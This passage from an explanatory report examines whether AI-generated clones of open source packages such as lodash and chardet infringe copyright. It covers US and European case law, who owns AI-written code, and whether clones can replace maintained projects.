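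The Munich court repeated its view in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music, and held Suno liable for damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 file, which loses some detail but is still a copy, according to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter. They had also heard about research on extracting training data. The Freelance says the ruling "directly contradicted" the Getty ruling. The two courts' descriptions of what happens inside a model do contradict each other, but the evidence about the two models was different.

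For cloning, these cases matter most to the companies that provide the models. If the Munich court is right, a model that has memorised lodash contains a copy of lodash, and its provider may need to comply with the licence. But what the model writes is not necessarily a copy. The court found copying in ChatGPT's answers because people could recognise the songs in them. A clone with no recognisable part of the original would be in a much better legal position, even if the model had memorised the whole original. Copied code is also harder to recognise than a copied song, because a task may require two programmers to write the same ten lines.

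### Comparing clones of old and new packages

An experiment could show how much training contributes to a clone. A model can't have memorised a package published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Researchers could have the same model clone packages published before and after that date, matched for size, purpose and programming language. They would need to cut off its internet access so that it couldn't download the originals.

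Some similarity is unavoidable, so they would also need human programmers who hadn't seen the originals to write versions from the same specifications. The contribution of training would then be:

(clone similarity − human similarity) for old packages, minus (clone similarity − human similarity) for new packages

Suppose, with invented numbers, that clones of old packages are 12% similar to the originals and human versions are 5% similar, a gap of 7 points. Suppose also that for new packages the figures are 6% and 5%, a gap of 1 point. Training would then account for the difference between the two gaps, about 6 points. Leaks through the specification should affect old and new packages about equally, so subtracting one gap from the other would remove most of their effect.

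The researchers should also report the longest matching passage in each clone, because an average can hide one copied function among hundreds of new ones. They could then sort the old packages by how many copies exist in public repositories. If memorisation is the cause, the extra similarity should be greatest for packages like lodash and close to zero for obscure ones.

The newer packages are the weak point of this design. AI now writes a large share of new code, so a clone might resemble a recent package only because similar models wrote both. That would raise the similarity for new packages and hide some of the effect of memorisation. To avoid this, the researchers could pay programmers to write a few dozen new packages by hand and keep them private until the test was over. Most of the budget would go on the programmers, since the clones would cost very little at Malus's prices.

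Blanchard's comparison with the detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox is an informal version of the human half of this test. It can't provide a similarity score to compare with chardet 7's, because those detectors are written in other programming languages. IBM's detector also drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet, so the human versions weren't fully independent. A proper test would have to record what each programmer had read.

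## How a court would decide whether a clone infringes

American law has no category for the "legally distinct code" that Malus promises its customers in sales copy Willison quoted in March. To prove infringement, the original's author would have to show that they own a valid copyright, that whoever made the clone copied the work, and that the copied material was protected expression.

Ownership is a hurdle for open source plaintiffs. Copyright is automatic, but the author of an American work has to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing. An author who registers only after the infringement began usually can't claim lawyers' fees or statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. That matters to maintainers who give their software away, because they have few lost sales to point to. Contributors also own only what they wrote. If Mark Pilgrim sued over chardet,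 he could rely only on what he added when he translated Mozilla's detector.

Copying rarely has witnesses, so claimants usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are similar. Access is easy to show for a public package, especially if the reading agent studied its source or the model was trained on it. Most of the argument would be about similarity. The defendant can answer that the task left few other ways to write the code, since two people who write the same lines independently don't infringe each other's copyright.

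### A clean room as evidence

Clean-room design is a way to produce evidence that similarities between two programs have a cause other than copying, and *NEC v. Intel* is the best example. Copyright law gives the method no special status.

Intel accused NEC, a Japanese chip maker, of copying the microcode of its 8086 and 8088 processors for NEC's V20 and V30. Microcode is the set of small built-in instructions that a processor uses to carry out larger ones. For the trial, an engineer who had the hardware but no access to either company's microcode wrote a clean-room version, according to Tech Monitor. NEC said it was very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. Tech Monitor reported that in February 1989 Judge William Gray ruled that copyright covers microcode but that Intel had failed to prove infringement. The trade blog Smarter MSP says the clean-room version was "persuasive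 evidence" in NEC's favour.

NEC hadn't designed its own chips in a clean room, and its engineer had studied Intel's microcode. The clean-room version was a control. If someone who had never seen Intel's code wrote something similar, the similarity probably came from the hardware. Human-written versions of a package could serve as a control in a case about an AI clone.

A defendant can win without a clean room, as NEC did. Using one doesn't guarantee a win, because even with a perfect record of what the writing agent received, the clone may contain twenty lines of the original that the model had memorised. NEC's victory also didn't make copying safe. Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* quoted a lawyer who thought the ruling would stop rivals from simply duplicating Intel's chips.

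### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

The main American test for similarity between programs comes from *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (Walker, 1992), decided by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. The case is also the closest precedent for Malus, because it concerned a program rewritten to remove someone else's code.

Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests so that it could run on different IBM operating systems. In January 1984 a programmer called Claude Arney left for a rival, Altai, and took copies of ADAPTER's source code. He used them to write a similar component, OSCAR, and about 30% of its code came from ADAPTER. Nobody else at Altai knew. Altai sold products containing this version of OSCAR for three years before Computer Associates found out and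 sued.

Altai's president then organised a rewrite. He excluded Arney, locked the ADAPTER code away and chose eight programmers who hadn't worked on OSCAR. They received a description of the operating system services that Altai's program needed and finished in about six months. Altai had to pay $364,444 for the first version. Computer Associates argued that the rewrite infringed too, because it kept ADAPTER's structure even though the copied code was gone.

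The court accepted that copyright can protect a program's structure, as it can protect the plot of a novel. Otherwise, in the words of an older case that the court quoted, a plagiarist could "escape by immaterial variations". To decide how much of the structure is protected, Walker set out three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** The court breaks the original program down into levels, from the individual lines of code up to its overall purpose. The trial judge had used object code, source code, parameter lists (the information that passes between parts of a program), the services the program needs from other software, and a general outline.
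2. **Filtration.** At each level, the court removes whatever copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, and also expression that efficiency dictates, because there may be only one or two good ways to do a task. It includes anything that outside factors dictate, such as the computer's hardware, compatibility with other programs, the needs of the customer's industry and widely accepted programming practice. Material from the public domain goes too.
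3. **Comparison.** The court compares what is left, which the opinion calls the "golden nugget", with the clone. It asks whether the clone copied any of it and how important that part was to the original.

The filtering applies to the original program, not the clone. Adding thousands of new lines to a clone therefore doesn't dilute what it took.

Altai won on the rewrite because it had almost no protected material in common with the original. Virtually no lines of code matched. A few parameter lists and macros (single instructions that set off a series of operations) resembled protected ones, but they contributed too little to the whole. The list of services didn't count because the operating system and the connected programs dictated it, and the organisation charts were too simple and obvious to count.

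The test is hard to apply without technical help. Gray told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that before a two-day tutorial he "didn't know the difference between a semiconductor and third base". The Second Circuit therefore lets trial judges use experts to compare programs, although for novels and songs it relies on how an ordinary reader or listener would react.

Most American appeals courts have since adopted this test or something close to it. The Third Circuit, which decided the Franklin case, had set a broader rule in *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), which treated a program's overall purpose as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. Under that rule, chardet's idea would be little more than "detect a text's encoding", and much of its design could be protected. The Second Circuit rejected the rule because a program contains many ideas, at least one for each of its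 parts. An author with a choice of courts would have reason to sue in the Third Circuit, though a judge there might well read *Whelan* more narrowly today.

### Left-pad and lodash

Ayrey and Nolan's demonstration package, left-pad, is an easy legal case. The table applies four of the trial judge's levels to it and to lodash, a much larger JavaScript library on Malus's price list.

| Level | left-pad | lodash |
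|---|---|---|
| Source code | Eleven lines, with one unusual choice | About 17,000 lines including comments, many of which another programmer would write differently |
| Parameter lists | The text, the target length and the padding character | Hundreds, some for functions that customers call and others purely internal |
| Services needed | JavaScript's own tools for converting and measuring text | Mostly standard features of JavaScript |
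| General outline | Find how much is missing, add it, return the text | A network of functions that share internal helpers |

In left-pad, filtration removes nearly everything. Other programs need the three parameters in their existing order. The computer scientist Philip Greenspun gives the similar example of a call that is the only way to do something through a standard library. The loop that adds one character at a time is so common that a court would probably remove it as accepted practice, although efficiency doesn't dictate it, since there are faster methods.

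The loop in left-pad uses an unusual counter that starts at −1 and goes up before each comparison, where most programmers would start at 0. The same counter in a clone would suggest copying, much as fictitious telephone listings showed that Feist had copied a directory. But copying doesn't always infringe, and one small choice in a loop is unlikely to qualify for copyright protection. The owner of left-pad would probably lose against anyone who had rewritten the rest.

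Someone who pasted in all eleven lines would take a greater risk. In Oracle's lawsuit against Google, the jury found that Google had infringed by copying rangeCheck, nine lines of Java that check whether two numbers fall within the limits of a list. The appeals court refused to treat the copying as too small to matter, although Oracle received no damages for it. Exact copying of a short, simple function can therefore infringe, so a clone of a large library is at risk if it contains even a few memorised functions.

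Lodash has more to protect, but not all of it is original. Lodash began as a fork of an earlier library, Underscore, and many of its public names come from there. Its functions are grouped into categories such as arrays, text and numbers, which is a fairly obvious way to arrange them. Within each category they are in alphabetical order, which the Supreme Court said in *Feist* isn't original.

The stronger claim is to the internal design. For example, lodash's four public functions for copying objects all call one hidden function with different settings. Its throttle function, which limits how often an action can run, is a few lines that call another function, debounce, with the "maxWait" option filled in. Another programmer could have written throttle separately. A defendant citing Computer Associates v. Altai would say that reusing debounce is simply efficient, and might be right about that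 one choice. But if a clone had the same hidden functions with the same division of work across hundreds of features, efficiency would be a poor explanation for all of it.

A court would still have to decide how much of that design is expression, and the Second Circuit said the limits were "not completely clear". It also suggested that copyright may be a "relatively weak barrier" to taking the ideas behind a program's code. Developers of large libraries therefore have a real claim against a close structural copy, but are unlikely to win against a clone that only offers the same functions.

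### Reading the original

An agent that reads source code makes at least a temporary copy of it. For closed software, the usual defence for this copying comes from two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade took apart the code on Sega's cartridges to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing a program that ran PlayStation games on a Mac.

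The copying in both cases was fair use, a defence that allows some unauthorised copying depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. Accolade and Connectix needed to copy the code to find out how it worked, and Connectix's final product contained none of Sony's code.

A recent case has made this defence less certain. ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, including headnotes, which are short summaries by Westlaw's editors of the legal points in judges' opinions. The trial judge declined to apply *Sega* and *Sony* because they concerned software code and because the copying in those cases was "necessary for competitors to innovate". Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found this treatment "a bit suspect".

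When ROSS appealed, the judges and lawyers spent some time on whether such copying has to be necessary, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use not copyrightability* reported that one judge said ROSS could have used the judicial opinions themselves. In September 2026 the court ruled against ROSS in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), because ROSS had used the material for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly.

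That reasoning is awkward for Malus, which says that its reading agents need only public documentation. If they turned out to read the source code as well, Malus could hardly argue that this was necessary. The ruling may not extend to Malus, though. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court stressed it wasn't deciding a generative AI case, but that lawyers expected litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

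Open source licences already allow people to copy and study the code, so Malus is unlikely to infringe just by reading the source. It could infringe if protected material from the source ends up in the clone.

### What the specification passes on

The specification is probably the weakest point in Malus's process. Altai's programmers worked from a description of what their program needed from the operating system. A specification that also described how ADAPTER was organised would have carried over the structure that Computer Associates was suing about.

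A step-by-step specification for left-pad has the same fault, and one for lodash could require the writing agent to make throttle call debounce and give the four copying functions a shared helper. Such a specification might itself be a derivative work, like a detailed scene-by-scene summary of a novel, and separating the two agents would be no defence.

Working from documentation alone reduces this risk, but documentation is also copyrighted. The court in ROSS held that Westlaw's headnotes had enough of a "creative spark" for protection, although its editors try to keep each one under 800 characters. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect expression when there are very few ways to state an idea. If the ruling stands, a maintainer could make a similar claim for a well-written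 description of a function. A specification can restate the facts in such a description, but a clone that includes the original's help text or examples may infringe even if all its code is new.

In a lawsuit, the claimant could demand the prompts, specifications and corrections through discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents. A complete record of these could be Malus's best evidence. But the claimant would first need grounds to sue, which are hard to find if the clone is inside a closed product. Computer Associates took three years to find out that a rival had copied its code for almost a third of a component.

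### Copied interfaces

A package's interface is the set of names and parameters through which other programs use it. In *Google v. Oracle*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021, Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java's interface for its Android phone system. These lines named each function and specified what it accepts and returns. Google wrote its own code to carry out the functions.

The court ruled six to two that Google's copying was fair use. Google had taken only what programmers needed to use their existing knowledge of Java on a new kind of device, and the lines it copied made up 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the Java software at issue. The judges assumed, without deciding, that copyright protected the copied lines.

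A Malus clone has a similar reason to copy names, because customers don't want to rewrite their own programs. But Google built a new platform, while the clone does the same job as the original in the same programs, so a court might find its purpose less transformative. The effect on the market would depend on the project. A maintainer who earns nothing from a package would struggle to show a loss, but a company that offers its code under the AGPL and sells businesses exceptions to that licence could point to customers who bought a clone instead.

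The defendant may not need fair use, since the Second Circuit's test excludes elements required for compatibility from the comparison between the two programs. The Third Circuit was less receptive to compatibility in Apple v. Franklin, where it called Franklin's wish for it a commercial goal. There is no general rule that interfaces may be copied, but since Google's victory over Oracle, copying them seems a smaller risk for Malus than using an overly detailed specification.

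### When a licence's conditions apply

Copyleft doesn't extend beyond copyright. Version 3 of the GPL defines modifying a program as copying or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". Version 2.1 of the LGPL, the old chardet's licence, covers the library and "any derivative work under copyright law". Pilgrim's point about Blanchard's exposure could therefore help prove access, but not that chardet 7 had to stay under the LGPL.

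Meeker thinks Richard Fontana was probably right to see no basis for requiring the LGPL. She considers chardet 7 one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen. She also thinks putting an AI model between the people who know the original and the people who make the new version can help manage the problem of exposure. That is plausible for information passed through the prompt, but the model's training makes it a less neutral intermediary than she suggests.

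Reading the code doesn't bind anyone to the licence by contract either. Under the GPL, people don't have to accept the licence to receive or run a program.

If a clone contains protected code, whoever distributes it needs the owner's permission and has to meet its conditions. A customer who didn't know about the copying can still be liable. For an MIT package, adding the missing credit may be enough to fix future copies. For a GPL package, the customer may have to either publish the source of the combined program or remove the copied part. American courts normally respond to infringement with damages and orders to stop, so a few copied functions wouldn't automatically make a company's whole product open source.

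### The European rule

The leading European case is *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in May 2012. SAS sells statistical software, and its customers write their own programs in the SAS language. World Programming built a rival product that could run those programs. The company studied a licensed copy of SAS's software and the manuals, but had no access to the source code.

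The court held that software copyright doesn't protect a program's functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. Someone with a licence to use a program may observe, study and test it to work out the ideas behind it, and a contract can't take that right away. A cloning service that works only from documentation and observed behaviour therefore has a strong case on these points.

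A service that reads the source is in a weaker position. The court warned that a competitor might be reproducing part of the program if it obtained the code for the language or the file format and used it to create similar elements. When the case went back to England, the judges rejected SAS's claim over the program but found that World Programming's manual had copied from SAS's manuals. A clone's documentation carries the same risk in America.

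European law reaches the same result by treating functionality as unprotected from the start, while an American court filters each program separately and may then turn to fair use. The EU has no general fair use defence, only specific exceptions. One lets people decompile a program (turn its machine code back into something readable) to make other software work with it, but only if they can't get the information elsewhere, and they may not use the results to write a program with substantially similar expression. This exception matters more for closed programs than for JavaScript packages, whose source code is already readable.

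Copying small passages may also be riskier in Europe. In a 2009 case about newspaper articles, the Court of Justice held that an extract of eleven words could infringe if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. Many short pieces of code would not meet that condition because the task leaves the programmer little choice in how to write them, but a distinctive piece might.

SAS had more success in the United States, where a court awarded it about $79 million because World Programming had broken SAS's licence terms and obtained the software by fraud. A separate copyright claim there failed in 2023 because SAS hadn't shown which parts of its program remained protected after filtration. Open source licences allow people to study the code, so a maintainer usually has no comparable contract claim and has to succeed on copyright.

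### Lawsuits and complaints over AI rewrites

As of 5 December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI-written clone of a program infringes the original, though several disputes have come close.

In June, Papermark, which makes open source software for sharing confidential documents with investors, accused the insurance startup Corgi of stealing its product. Papermark's co-founder Marc Seitz posted screenshots in which Corgi's new Dataroom described the same features in the same words. He called it "fraud" and said it infringed Papermark's copyright and licence, according to a TechCrunch report in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI and Anthropic wrestle with White House review process*. Corgi replied, "No code was used from Papermark," and its chief executive posted a comparison to show the code was different.

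Corgi's answer deals with only part of the complaint. Different code is a good defence to a claim that code was copied, and anyone may offer the same features. But copyright can also protect the text in an interface. Button labels such as "Upload file" are too short to be protected, but whole sentences of explanation might be. If that text came from Papermark's repository, copying it could breach the licence even if Corgi wrote every line of code itself. Open Source For You's *Corgi Denies Copying Code In Open Source Dispute* connects the case with the debate over AI-written software, but how Corgi made Dataroom isn't publicly established. No lawsuit is known to have followed.

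The security company Runlayer sued the software company Rippling over what a Rippling insider allegedly called "a 1 to 1 copy" of Runlayer's product. The Next Web's *Runlayer showed Rippling its source code* reports that Runlayer had shared its code under a confidentiality agreement, and that it is suing for trade-secret theft, unfair competition and breach of contract. Such claims can succeed even when a copyright claim fails. In *Altai*, the Second Circuit found that the rewrite didn't infringe copyright, but sent the trade-secret claim back for reconsideration because the rewrite might still have used secrets that Arney took. An open source maintainer can't claim that published code is a trade secret.

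The closest thing to a direct test involved Anthropic's Claude Code. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* reports that after the program's source code leaked, a developer called Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite its core in Python and published the result as Claw-Code. The leak led to takedown notices, which are formal requests for a website to remove infringing material, but a host can act on these without a court deciding whether the material infringes. Jin's rewrite would be harder to defend than a clone written from a specification, because it started from the original code and translating a work into another language is a standard example of making a derivative work.

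Programmers have also sued OpenAI and Microsoft over Copilot, an AI coding assistant that learned from public code on GitHub. Their appeal concerned a rule against removing copyright notices, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case in 2026. The court found that they hadn't given proper notice of a theory about what went into the AI, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. It also held that Copilot writes new code rather than copies with the notices removed, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove: Ninth Circuit Holds Copilot Creates New Code, Not Stripped Copies*. The ruling makes the rule less useful against clones that lack the original's credits, but it doesn't decide whether a particular clone copies protected code.

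A company with closed software may well bring the first major case. In October Brandon Thomas released ArtCraft, open source versions of seven Adobe programs that he reportedly built with Claude. He says they are clean-room work, based on public specifications and on observing how Adobe's software behaves. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, says nobody yet knows whether that description stands up to scrutiny, and would not be surprised to see litigation over this kind of AI-assisted work. Adobe could pay experts to analyse both sets of programs, which few open source maintainers could afford.

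## Whether anyone owns the clone

Malus promises customers code that they will "own outright". Owning software usually means being able to stop others from copying it, a power that normally comes from copyright. But American copyright requires a human author. In Malus's process, one AI agent writes the specification and another writes the code, while the customer supplies a list of package names and a payment. So even if a clone doesn't infringe anyone's copyright, it may not be protected by copyright itself.

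### What counts as human authorship

In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). That can happen if the person's own work is still visible in the output, or if they arrange or change the output creatively.

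The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). Its example was an AI picture of a cat in a robe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so the software filled these in, and it also added an out-of-place human hand. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes someone an author.

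The same reasoning applies to code. Someone who asks for a function that delays an action until a burst of requests has stopped leaves the model to choose the helper functions, the data structures and the order of the steps. Those choices are the expression that copyright would protect. A programmer who wrote out every step would have a better claim, because the AI would be doing something closer to translation. That doesn't help much with a clone, because the detailed steps would probably come from the original package, and including more of them in the specification would increase the risk of infringement.

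People can also gain copyright by selecting and arranging AI material. Kris Kashtanova made the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The Copyright Office refused protection for the individual pictures but accepted it for Kashtanova's text and the arrangement of text and pictures. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) applies this to software. A developer who designs a program's structure and has AI write some of the parts can own the program as a whole without owning those parts. This helps ordinary AI-assisted programmers more than Malus customers, who design nothing and receive a clone that has to match much of the original's visible structure.

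### What the Supreme Court left undecided

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without giving reasons, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

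Thaler had given up the argument that he was the author himself, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, so the courts never had to decide how much a person must contribute. Declining a case sets no precedent, so Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* goes too far in concluding that the Supreme Court's refusal "essentially applies this principle nationwide". Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up human authorship in a later case. The Copyright Office does apply its view nationwide, but an applicant it turns down can still sue an alleged infringer and ask the court to disagree.

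A case in Colorado may provide some of the missing detail. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts in Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He compares AI to a camera and cites an 1884 decision in which the Supreme Court accepted that photographers can be authors, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*. The Copyright Office answers that applicants must limit their claims to their own contributions, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed.

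Even if Allen wins, a Malus customer who uploads a manifest will have a much weaker claim than Allen, who wrote 600 prompts for one picture. An engineer who directs an AI model closely for weeks might benefit more from that ruling.

These disputes are all about pictures, and no American court appears to have decided who owns an AI-written program. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, doubts that the question is as settled as people on social media assume. Google reported this year that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024. If none of that code had copyright, Guadamuz argues, the basis for software licences, company valuations and mergers would be at risk. He thinks the law may have to change, or that existing rules may already be flexible enough. Existing rules could well cover code that engineers plan, select and rework, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how much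 of Google's code lacks copyright. They offer less protection to a company that buys a finished clone and never looks at the code.

### Europe, Britain and Ireland

The EU has no specific law on who owns AI output, but its Court of Justice ties copyright to a person's free and creative choices. FSFE concludes that code written entirely by AI is therefore in the public domain in most of the EU. A Prague court held in 2023 that writing a prompt doesn't generally make someone the author of the resulting image. More recently, Munich District Court, a lower court than the one that ruled for GEMA, rejected a copyright claim over three AI-made logos. It accepted, however, that repeated prompting might in some cases leave enough of the user's personality in the result. The US Copyright Office compared repeated prompting to rolling dice again, so a claim based on it may have a slightly better chance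 in Munich than in the US.

Two countries have gone further in legislation. Since October 2025, Italian law has specified that copyright covers human works made with AI's help, if they result from the author's own intellectual effort. Ukraine has created a separate right in computer-generated output, which can belong to the software's owner or a lawful user.

A Malus customer has the best chance of owning the clone under British law. Under a 1988 act, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements needed to create it. Ireland has almost the same rule, unlike the rest of the EU. According to FSFE, no British court has yet applied the rule to the output of a language model. A court would also have to explain how a program with no human author can meet the separate requirement that a work be original.

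If the rule does apply, Malus, rather than its customer, may be the author. The customer chose the package and paid, but Malus built the system, wrote the agents' instructions and ran the agents.

### What the MalusCorp-0 licence grants

MalusCorp-0, the licence that comes with every clone, places no obligations on the customer. But a licence only gives permission to use something and doesn't transfer ownership. In Britain and the United States, transferring copyright requires a signed document. If Malus owns copyright in a clone and grants only a licence, it can sell the same files to the customer's competitor.

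If nobody owns copyright in the clone, the customer doesn't need the permission that MalusCorp-0 gives. This is harmless to someone who only wants to run the code. It is a problem for a company that wants to charge others for a licence or promise an investor that it owns its software, because Malus can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist.

### Who could stop a third party

If a company buys the lodash clone and uses it unedited on its website, any visitor can save a copy, because browsers download JavaScript to run it. In the United States, the company probably couldn't use copyright to stop a rival from copying the file. Trade secret law wouldn't help either, since the company has sent the code to the public.

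A contract might stop some people from copying the clone. In 1996 a federal appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM telephone directory against a buyer who had put the listings online, even though the court assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so it wouldn't bind a rival who got the clone from somebody else. Some courts have also held that federal copyright law overrides contract claims that do little more than forbid copying. Lodash's author might be the only person with a strong claim against the rival, if the clone turned out to contain some of the original code.

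Suppose an engineer spends two months on the clone, redesigning its internal modules and rewriting a fifth of its functions. The engineer's employer would normally own copyright in that work and could sue someone who copied it. A rival could still copy the other four-fifths. Under the test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a court would presumably exclude the AI-written code before comparing the two programs, as it does with other unprotected material.

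The edits also have to be creative. Renaming variables or fixing a typo would add little or nothing. And the company would need to prove which parts its engineer wrote, which is hard years later without records. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses have started to document engineers' contributions, keep people involved in their most valuable projects, and rely more on trade secrets.

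Trade secret law is the best protection for a clone that stays on a company's own servers, because it applies regardless of who or what wrote the code. The company has to take reasonable steps to keep the code secret, and the code has to be valuable partly because others don't have it. The company could then sue an employee who took a copy to a competitor, or an intruder who stole one. Confidentiality agreements would also let it sue staff and suppliers for breach of contract. It would need such an agreement with Malus, which has had the code from the start.

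Trade secret law protects the clone only weakly because it allows independent creation. A competitor can order its own clone of the same public package for a few dollars, so a court might doubt that the first one was secret. The company's own additions to its clone would be easier to protect.

A clone suits companies that want to escape the AGPL and keep the source code of an online service private. They may not care that they have no copyright in it, since outsiders never get the code. The lack of copyright matters more when a company has to deliver software to customers, especially in readable form.

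### When copyleft projects use AI

Maintainers have the same problem with their own AI-written code, and they can't solve it by keeping the code secret, because they publish everything. Copyleft works only if people need permission to copy, and nobody needs permission to copy code that has no copyright. Version 3 of the GPL defines the program it covers as "any copyrightable work".

Youssuff (2026) warns in *AI Code is Hollowing Out Open Source* that "value leaks out of the project" as maintainers accept more AI contributions, because companies can put those contributions into closed products. The legal scholar Asay similarly argues in *Artificial Code* that open source code gave AI developers a large, legally low-risk supply of training material, and that the models they trained on it now threaten the legal basis of open source licences.

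The danger depends on how much of the project AI wrote and whether that code is self-contained. A company couldn't take the whole Linux kernel just because AI had written a few patches, since people wrote most of it and still own their contributions. It might safely take one self-contained driver that AI wrote entirely. A project that AI wrote almost entirely is the most exposed. Blanchard avoided the problem with chardet by switching to 0BSD, a licence with no conditions to enforce, but a maintainer who wants companies to share their changes can't do that.

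For now, uncertainty about who wrote the code gives maintainers some protection. FSFE says it is nearly impossible to tell whether AI or a person wrote a particular line, so a company that copies a driver risks finding out in court that a programmer wrote half of it. The Software Freedom Conservancy recommends that contributors record in the project's change history which AI system they used and how. These records would help a maintainer show which parts people wrote, but they would also help a company identify which parts it could probably take without following the licence. Hiding the use of AI would be worse, because the maintainer might then claim rights that don't exist and lose credibility when the AI use was discovered.

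Contract law is a possible fallback. In the programmers' case over GitHub Copilot, the trial court let claims for breach of open source licences go ahead, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*, but it decided only not to dismiss them early. A licence that covers only copyrightable works is also a poor basis for a contract claim over code that has no copyright.

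### Perens on the future of licensing

Bruce Perens argues that people can use AI to rewrite open source code and release it under any licence, or none, according to Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening*. The blog infers that using copyright to prevent this is now "effectively pointless", and expects the same to happen to commercial software.

"None" is the more accurate half of Perens's conclusion. Someone who clones a GPL package can put a commercial licence on the clone, but an American competitor could probably ignore that licence if no person had contributed enough to be an author. His view also assumes that the clone contains no protected code from the original, which is least certain for the popular packages that models have seen most often. It applies only to people who make or buy a clone. A company that ships the original GPL package with its product still has to follow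 the GPL.

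## Whether a clone can replace a maintained project

Even a clone that infringes no copyright is useful only if it does the original's job and keeps doing it. Ayrey and Nolan wrote in the abstract of their FOSDEM talk that AI agents could already recreate "in seconds" 90% of the open source supply chain, the set of outside packages that companies build their own software from.

Ayrey and Nolan gave no count or method for the 90% figure. It could refer to packages, downloads or lines of code, and the true share would differ a lot between them. npm holds a great many packages about as simple as left-pad, so 90% is believable as a share of packages. The dependencies that a company's products rely on most are often much larger, and Ayrey and Nolan didn't report testing a clone of one in a real product.

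The claim that cloning takes seconds is harder to believe. Lodash has about 17,000 lines. At ten tokens a line, a model would have to write 170,000 tokens, which takes 28 minutes at 100 tokens a second, before anyone has run the code. A service could finish sooner by dividing the work among a hundred agents, but it would have to coordinate them so that their parts fit together. The claim makes most sense as a statement about small packages, made by two people who wanted to alarm their audience.

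### Deleted, sabotaged and infected packages

Malus offers security as well as freedom from licences. According to *GPL Violation as a Service*, one of its arguments is that open source software comes without support guarantees. Malus doesn't guarantee its own clones, so the same complaint applies to them. But companies do run code from strangers whom they don't pay and can't dismiss, and this has gone wrong several times.

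| Incident | What happened | Would a clone have helped? | What else would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad, 2016 | The maintainer deleted it after a dispute over the name of another package | Yes | Keeping a copy |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Attackers could take over computers through a feature of log4j | Only if the clone lacked the feature | Installing the fixes quickly |
| colors.js and faker.js, 2022 | Their maintainer, who had complained about unpaid work for large companies, put an endless loop in one and emptied the other | Yes | Staying on the previous version |
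| node-ipc, 2022 | The maintainer added code that wiped files in Russia and Belarus | Yes, if Malus had copied an earlier version | Staying on the previous version |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | A worm stole developers' npm keys and used them to publish infected versions of their packages | Yes, for the packages cloned | Waiting a few days before installing new versions |

The Shai-Hulud worm looked for keys on infected computers with TruffleHog, Ayrey's own scanner.

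A company that keeps a clone to itself has no outside maintainer who could delete it, sabotage it or lose control of an npm account. This advantage has probably grown. *FOSDEM 2026 observations and key takeaways* (eScience Center, 2026) reports that two keynote speakers at the same FOSDEM, Michiel Leenaars of the NLnet foundation and Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool cURL, warned that language models help attackers find and exploit flaws in open source code. An attack written for lodash might also fail against a clone that does the same job with different code.

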